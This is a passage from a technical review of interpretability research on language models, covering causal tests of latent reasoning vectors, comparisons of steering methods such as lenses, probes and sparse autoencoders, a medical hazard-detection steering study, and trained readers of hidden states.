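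In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) ran the twin test on arithmetic problems, changing one number in each question. After the swap, Coconut gave the twin's answer in 7% of pairs and CODI in 32%. Their method, FLaRe, compresses written reasoning into eight vectors and trains a model to produce such vectors from random noise. It gave the twin's answer in 40% of pairs after its first training stage and 37% after its second. These figures may understate how much the models use their vectors, since vectors that contain a mistake will rarely lead to the twin's correct answer. In pairs where FLaRe had solved both questions before the swap, the rates for the two stages were 91% and 76%.

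In another test, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem and replaced some of its hidden states with those from a run on another problem. In arithmetic, copying the hidden states at all the vector positions in a given layer restored the other run's output better than copying those at the prompt positions, in both Coconut and CODI. For the graph questions, copying the states at the vector positions restored nothing. These hidden states have already received information from the question through attention, so they may contain more than the vectors that Ouali and colleagues swapped.

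The choice of replacement matters too. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a latent reasoning model to play chess. Replacing its vectors with one fixed vector or with noise of matching size didn't change how often its moves were legal, and removing them had little effect. Replacing them with zeros reduced the share of legal moves from 48% to 1%, and from 61% to 9% in a version with further training. The model evidently didn't need the content of its vectors, but it performed badly when given zeros. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that reason about images.

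This makes the results of Li and colleagues, who set one vector at a time to zero, harder to interpret. Several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more on GSM8K, while the share on commonsense questions was mostly below 10%. Arithmetic probably depends more on the vectors, but some of the changes may be due to the zeros themselves.

A latent chain can also carry essential information. In one set of experiments in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model could rebuild the rest of the chain from a single intact vector and give its usual answer, but destroying that vector broke the chain.

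### Edits guided by interpretability

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tried to improve the answers using what they had read from the vectors. They trained a linear map from the vectors to the hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step. The mapped vectors had a much higher cosine similarity to these hidden states than the unmapped vectors did. With the logit lens, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

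The paper's causal tests are less favourable than its conclusion that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning. Removing all six vectors changed 10.7% of the answers. Inserting the complete set from another problem changed only 2.5%, while inserting another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. The paper nevertheless describes the vector result as "effective plan transfer", citing a direction score of 48.3%. If the score is the percentage of shifts that go toward the other problem's answer, random shifts would score about the same.

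Small targeted edits had a larger effect. Turning an early vector toward one stored from a similar training problem changed 21.5% of the answers. Moving it along the gradient that raises the correct answer's probability changed 24.1%. That gradient can point in any direction, so the second result shows that the output is sensitive to the vector, but not that the vector normally holds a reasoning step. As described, the gradient edit also requires knowing the correct answer beforehand, so its gains might not be available on a new problem.

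Across three models and four sets of questions, the edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain on GSM8K, from 50.4% to 52.2%, is about 24 more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions. The appendix gives the same accuracies for the validation data, which the researchers used to choose the strength of each edit, so tuning may account for part of the improvement.

### Place, content and causal role

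A known place, readable content and a causal role are three separate properties. Coconut's design fixes only the place.

Hao and colleagues had also found readable content in Coconut's vectors on the graph questions. The output layer assigned probability to several possible next steps, and the correct path gained probability as the chain went on. They interpreted this as a search over several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the placeholder model, which doesn't feed hidden states back. Removing the vectors hardly affected Coconut's answers either, so the readable pattern is not evidence that the model solves these questions by searching in its vectors.

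The evidence from arithmetic is better but still incomplete. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for a complete correct solution among the top ten tokens at each vector and the numbers in the question. They found one in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of those answered incorrectly. Solutions taken from other problems appeared in at most 8%.

The researchers then changed numbers in the question and checked whether the results decoded from the vectors changed accordingly. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step passed all three checks in 67% of correctly answered problems. This is good evidence that the vectors hold the intermediate results, because a fixed pattern would not change with the new numbers. But the researchers did not edit the vectors directly, and they do not claim that the model uses what they decoded.

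Vectors can also become harder to read while the model still depends on them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of problems with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points. On GSM8K, the larger model still depended on at least some of its vectors.

As in Mittal and colleagues' explicit models, a model can encode the right information and still fail to use it correctly. FLaRe has a separate decoder that turns its vectors back into written reasoning. In one comparison, the decoded reasoning reached the correct answer on 61.3% of problems, while the model's own answers from the same vectors were correct on 50.7%. Some of this gap may come from the decoder, which is a larger model and can repair small errors as it writes.

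### Editing a written step

In written reasoning, anyone can find a step, read it and change it. To edit the first result in the team example, a person replaces 8 with 9 in the text and lets the model continue. This requires no alignment map or collection of averaged vectors, and the model computes all its later hidden states from the edited text.

Edits to written reasoning often have a strong effect. In Ouali and colleagues' test, a model that reasoned in words gave the twin's answer in 97% of pairs. However, a written solution usually ends with the result, so the model may just copy it. A CODI vector chain may lack the final result, as in Cywinski and colleagues' model, and then the model has to do the last calculation itself. The gap between 97% and 32% therefore doesn't only reflect how much each model relies on its intermediate steps.

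When Zhang and colleagues swapped the written reasoning between exam questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, and 52.8% of its answers changed. The rest stayed the same even though the reasoning came from another question. Some would have matched by chance because the test was multiple-choice, but the model could also still read the question and answer it directly.

Written reasoning, like Coconut's vectors, need not carry the computation, because the model can work out an answer in its layers while reading the question. It can then write a plausible explanation. The hidden states at the positions of the written words may also hold information that the words don't express, and later positions can attend to those states.

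Text can help even when it describes no step of the solution. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models produced filler such as counting or the digits of pi before answering. On four-digit multiplication, filler made the correct answer more likely in Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Preventing the filler positions from attending to any earlier text changed accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore can't have come from hidden work on the question at those positions, and how the filler helped is still unclear.

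## Bottlenecks, probes and other readers tested on language models

An edit of a slope or a game board has one correct result, so researchers can check it exactly, but this is rarely possible with ordinary text. If someone strengthens the concept "coffee" while a language model continues a sentence about holidays, many continuations would be acceptable. Researchers usually call this kind of edit during generation "steering", and they check that the text shows the intended change, remains fluent and fits the prompt. Because these criteria are the same for every method, researchers can use them to compare tools that read a model in very different ways.

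### Turning readers into editing tools

A probe gives one score, the logit lens gives a score for every token, and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of active features. Only the sparse autoencoder comes with a rule for turning changed scores back into a hidden state. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, supplied such a rule for the others. They treat each method as an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into readable scores $z$, and a decoder $g$, which turns scores back into a hidden state:

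$$z = \sigma(hD), \qquad z' = \mathrm{edit}(z), \qquad h' = g(z').$$

The matrix $D$ has one column for each readable feature. The function $\sigma$ often leaves the scores unchanged. The methods fill in this scheme as follows:

- For the logit lens, $D$ is the model's output layer. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of $D$, which finds the hidden state whose scores come closest to the edited ones.
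- The tuned lens works in the same way, but first passes the hidden state through a linear map that researchers have trained for that layer.
- A sparse autoencoder already has a trained decoder.
- A probe's single score is too little to rebuild a hidden state from, so the researchers add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the original state.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "tea" with the column (1, 0) and "coffee" with the column (1, 1). The state (2, −1) gives tea a score of 2 and coffee a score of 1. An edit raises the coffee score to 3 and keeps the tea score at 2. Only the state (2, 1) has these scores, so the decoder returns it. Adding coffee's column to the original state would instead give (3, 0), which raises both scores to 3. In a real model the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so usually no state has exactly the edited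 scores and the decoder can only approximate them.

### Success and coherence

The framework has two measures. The intervention success rate is the share of continuations in which the strengthened concept appears. The coherence–intervention tradeoff shows how much text quality falls as this rate rises. Llama 3.1 8B rated coherence, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

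Bhalla and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics, such as chess, snow and San Francisco. The two lenses did best. While coherence stayed within one point of its normal average, the logit lens succeeded in about 50% of cases and the tuned lens in about 60%. Simply asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any edit. (GPT-2 small cannot follow instructions, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.)

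The probes identified their topics with 100% accuracy on test data, but edits along their directions had to be much larger to succeed. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up accidental regularities in the training sentences. The researchers blame unreliable labels for the weak results of the sparse autoencoders. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans, so strengthening it did not always produce text about coffee.

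However, the test favours the lenses because it counts an edit as a success if the topic word appears, and a lens edit directly raises that word's score. In GPT-2 small, lens edits of a fixed strength worked far better in the later layers, where little computation remains between the edit and the output. An edit there could make the model output the word "coffee" without changing anything it computes about coffee.

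In support of this reading, sparse autoencoders edited along directions nearly perpendicular to those of the lenses, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses pick up what the model is about to write, while sparse autoencoders and probes tend to pick up what it has already read. Two tools can therefore both seem to edit "coffee" while changing different things.

No editing method worked reliably on three broader concepts: religion, gendered language and French. The logit lens could not be used for French, because no short list of tokens represents a language. One edit toward religion produced the claim that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim". Prompting was again generally the best option.

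### AxBench and the dispute over sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on many more concepts. It used two layers in each of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of published sparse autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

The benchmark tests detection and steering separately. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

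$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A response that mentions the concept fluently but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2, and its overall score is 0 although the ordinary average would be 1.33.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, which retrains some or all of the model's weights. Methods that use hidden states were best at detection, particularly the difference between the average hidden states of examples with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than this difference on both tests. One method, which learns a single direction from labelled examples and trains it for detection and steering together, was competitive on both.

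Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels caused part of this result. Their edit sets the activity $z_f$ of one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ and then adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, w_f,$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's direction in the decoder. The edit therefore has the same form as adding a difference of averages. The two methods differ only in how people find the direction and set its strength.

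Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the features by measuring how often each one was active in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matching this to users' tags for the posts. They discarded features that scored low on an indicator of steering ability, kept the 50 best remaining matches and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but fell short of prompting.

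The comparison favours the autoencoders because it compares selected promising features with an average over hundreds of concepts. It still shows that some features steer well and that automatic labels can make them hard to find. But finding them required labelled data, which removes one of the main reasons for using an autoencoder when people already know which concept they want.

### From a general tone to an exact word

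In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how precisely the target specifies the output. At level 1, the model should express something general, such as enthusiasm. At level 2, it should do so in a certain way, such as with celebratory emphasis, and at level 3, it should include an exact expression, such as "hooray". The targets covered personality, sentiment and language features.

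The table averages the paper's detailed scores for Gemma 2 9B over these three areas. The score is again a harmonic mean, here on a scale from 0 to 4. The trained vector comes from RePS, which learns a direction from pairs of responses in which one matches the target and the other does not.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
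| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The level averages in the paper's text are somewhat lower for the edits but show the same decline. Adding a vector works as well as prompting when the target is broad, but when the target is an exact word, the difference of averages does hardly better than no steering. Results on a Qwen and a Llama model were similar.

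This is consistent with the lenses' success in producing particular words. Xu and colleagues tested neither lenses nor sparse autoencoders, and the vectors they tested were averages or compromises over many responses. Such a vector can shift the general tone, but making a word appear once, in a suitable place, requires a change that depends on the position in the text.

Prompting ranks first on usefulness, but it doesn't reveal any variable inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the comparison somewhat unfair to the other methods, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

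### Four methods on a medical task

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on detecting hazards in 400 short patient messages and case descriptions, a task where mistakes have consequences. Doctors judged that 144 described a hazard requiring action, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 were benign. A language model wrote a free-form reply to each one. The reply counted as detecting a hazard if it contained any of a set of phrases, such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

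The study used Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with a concept bottleneck of 33,732 named medical concepts, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards, and Qwen detected 65. Each of the study's four arms used a different tool to try to correct the missed hazards without losing the correct detections.

For each case in the concept bottleneck arm, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between detected and missed hazards of the same kind, excluding that case from the comparison. They overwrote these concepts with fixed values from 0 to 1 or with values that had occurred in detected cases. The reported counts cover the 132 hazards that a doctor wrote for the study.

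The sparse autoencoder arm used an autoencoder trained on Qwen's hidden states at layer 14. Of its 16,384 features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. The intervention set the top 20 to their average activity in detected cases, or to twice that.

In the logit lens arm, the researchers tracked the ranks of words such as "911" and "ambulance" through the layers. At layer 22, where the ranks differed most between detected and missed hazards, they added a vector to the hidden state. The vector pointed from the average state of the missed hazards to the average state of the detected ones.

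In the probe arm, linear probes distinguished hazards from benign cases with an AUROC that reached 0.982 at layer 23. The edit in this arm again added the difference between the average states of detected and missed hazards, which the paper calls a truthfulness separator vector.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
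| Chosen concepts set to a high normal value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features, normal or double activity | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Difference vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Difference vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
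| Difference vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Difference vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Editing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than editing the chosen ones, though the difference was not significant. The strongest edit in the probe arm has no random control because the researchers ran out of computing time. At strength 5, the difference vector had a net gain of 10 while the random direction had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters. At strength 1, the direction made no difference.

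Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but cannot act on it. They put this gap at 53 percentage points and conclude that current methods correct only a minority of the errors.

### How far the triage results reach

The 53 points come from subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%), which is a different measure. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the model flags at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe at layer 23 classified 96.3% of the cases correctly and Qwen classified 70.3% correctly (65 hazards and 216 benign cases), a gap of 26 points.

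Even this may overstate what the probe found. The cases come from two sources. A doctor wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The written half contains 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A detector that recognises only the source, and calls every written case a hazard, has an AUROC of

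$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

and an accuracy of 80%, better than Qwen's. The probe did better still, so it must have used something else as well, but differences in writing style could explain much of its score. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer. Testing the probe on the written cases alone would remove this shortcut.

The count of errors is also uncertain. The phrase list matched "call your doctor" but missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined list raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, which leaves 39 missed hazards instead of 79. About half of the replies the edits were meant to fix may therefore have been correct already. Basu and colleagues point out that they applied the same list before and after each edit. But if a reply was already correct, an edit could only change its wording, so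 the share of real errors that the edits corrected remains unknown.

The study counts damage only among correctly detected hazards. An edit that made Qwen raise the alarm for every message would correct all 79 missed hazards and preserve all 65 correct detections, but it would also produce a false alarm for every benign case. The paper does not report how many benign cases changed, so the gain of 15 could partly reflect a general shift toward caution. The researchers also tested the difference vectors on the same cases they had used to calculate them.

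The arms differ in what they can show about their methods:

- Steerling was hardly able to do the task. It flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases, so there was little correct judgement for an edit to bring out. With random concepts set to 0, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had detected. The new answers were almost independent of the old ones, as one would expect if the model had simply answered again. The baseline replies involved random sampling, and the listed conditions include no second run without an edit.
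- The autoencoder saw 62,662 tokens in training, fewer than four for each feature. Replacing a hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction normally changes at least some wording. Basu and colleagues explain the complete lack of change by saying that later layers compensated, but the edit may also have failed to reach the model.
- The logit lens looked for words like "911" at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the first word of its reply. A reply can recommend an ambulance without starting with that word, so the low ranks say little about whether the model has recognised the hazard.
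- Neither the lens nor the probe supplied the direction for an edit. Both arms used the difference between detected and missed hazards, one layer apart. At layer 23 this vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from benign cases.

The study also ran the bottleneck and the probe on different models, so its results cannot be used to rank them. It used one way of choosing and setting concepts in Steerling, and another, such as the developer's own, might do better. The study does show that the concept edits it tested did no better than random ones, and that a strong push along a difference of averages helped somewhat. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to people for review, though the probe would first have to work on messages from a single source.

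### Adding named units, or building sparsity in

A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the concept someone wants to edit. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into vectors. Their autoencoder had 65,536 features, but only 19% scored above average both for how clearly they matched a concept and for how well they steered the output. The autoencoder covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words.

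They therefore kept the 30,000 best features and added a bottleneck with named units for the missing concepts. Another image model supplied the labels, so nobody had to annotate pictures by hand. They trained the named units to match their concepts, to help rebuild the original vector, and to keep the concept readable in the rebuilt vector.

The causal test used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers gave it a blank white image, set one unit to a high value and asked for a one-word description. They then measured how similar the answer was to the unit's name. In a second version they also set all the other units to zero, which gave the following results:

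| Units | Match between unit and concept | Match between answer and concept |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Named units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept features and named units together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The named units were the easiest to interpret but steered less well than the features the researchers had kept, partly because the researchers had chosen those features in part for their steering scores. Steering improved over the original autoencoder because the researchers discarded weak features, and the named units slightly lowered the average. The named units still make it possible to edit concepts that would otherwise have no unit. The experiments covered models that take images as input. The test used a blank picture, which contains nothing an edit could damage, so it provides little evidence about side effects.

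Engineers can also build sparse features into a language model from the start. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) changed most layers of a transformer so that each hidden state keeps only its 64 largest entries. Individual entries often respond to a narrow set of words, and strengthening one that stands for "work" moves the generated text toward that subject. The method needs no separate autoencoder, so if a concept has no entry, failed autoencoder training cannot be the cause.

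The restriction makes the model itself perform worse. Takahashi and colleagues' largest model answered 32.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 64.1% for the same model without the restriction, although they describe the loss of performance as small. Guessing would give about 25% on questions with four options.

### Readers that answer in words

A language model can also serve as the reader. In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, a second model receives the first model's hidden states and answers questions about them in ordinary language. To create training examples, researchers run the first model on prompts designed to produce a property, such as a persona or a goal, and pair the resulting hidden states with a question and its correct answer. Another language model writes both the prompts and the questions, as Barez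 and colleagues describe. Researchers then fine-tune the reader on these examples, because an untrained model has never received such hidden states as input.

People can ask such a reader anything, so they don't need to choose a list of variables in advance. But it is the most powerful probe in this comparison, so it may work out answers that the first model never computed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the related question of whether such a reader's descriptions contain anything about the model that its input would not reveal. A simple control is to give a second reader the prompt text instead of the hidden states and compare the answers.

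Pan and colleagues also used their reader for editing. They chose a question and the answer they wanted, then backpropagated the reader's error into the first model, for example to change the sentiment of its text. This resembles the edits in Othello-GPT and in intervenable classifiers, and again only the first model's own output can show that the edit worked.

Later work has mainly widened the range of questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that earlier readers covered narrow subjects, such as what a model believes about its user, and that researchers tested them on data similar to their training data. It trains readers on more varied tasks and evaluates them on very different ones, where success shows that a reader can extract information in new situations. Barez and colleagues list generalisation to new cases among the method's unsolved problems.

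*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the published code and trained model. It gives no score for LatentQA, since a broken copy would have made the paper's own method look better. The team instead tried a reader that needed no training. They averaged a document's hidden states, inserted the result into a new prompt and let the model continue. When the prompt requested the document's topic, the model generated text stating that the document was empty. A prompt that began like a scientific abstract produced text with a weak trace of the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs became repetitive.

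### What each method needs and what its success shows

The methods differ in what people must know beforehand, when they must do the work, and what a good result means. The table includes alignment search and bottlenecks without labels, which have not been tested on these language-model benchmarks.

| Method | Labels needed | When the cost falls | What it can discover unasked | What its success shows |
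|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without labels | None for training, known latents for reading | Before and during training | A useful summary of the context, without names | The answer depends on the context only through this place. A readout shows what the place contains |
| Concept bottleneck | Concept labels, from people or another model | During training, sometimes with a loss of accuracy | Nothing outside the list | A correct edit shows that the output depends on the unit, which may carry more than its name |
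| Linear probe | Values of one variable | After training, at little expense | Nothing | The variable, or something correlated with it, is decodable |
| Difference of averages | Examples with and without the concept | After training, at little expense | Nothing | Adding the direction changes the output as intended, perhaps along with other things |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | None, though the tuned lens needs training on text | After training, at little expense | Concepts that a single token can express | The state favours certain words, and an edit can make them more likely |
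| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but labels or a language model for naming features | After training, at considerable expense | Features that nobody had listed | A feature is active on certain inputs. An edit shows whether its direction also affects the output |
| Distributed alignment search | A proposed algorithm and its counterfactual answers | After training, with a new search for each variable and location | Nothing | Swapping the subspace gives the correct counterfactuals on the inputs tested |
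| Reader that answers in words | Questions and answers about hidden states, which a language model can write | After training, to fine-tune a second model | Anything that its answers happen to mention | The reader can infer the answer from the hidden states. A causal claim needs a test of the first model's output |
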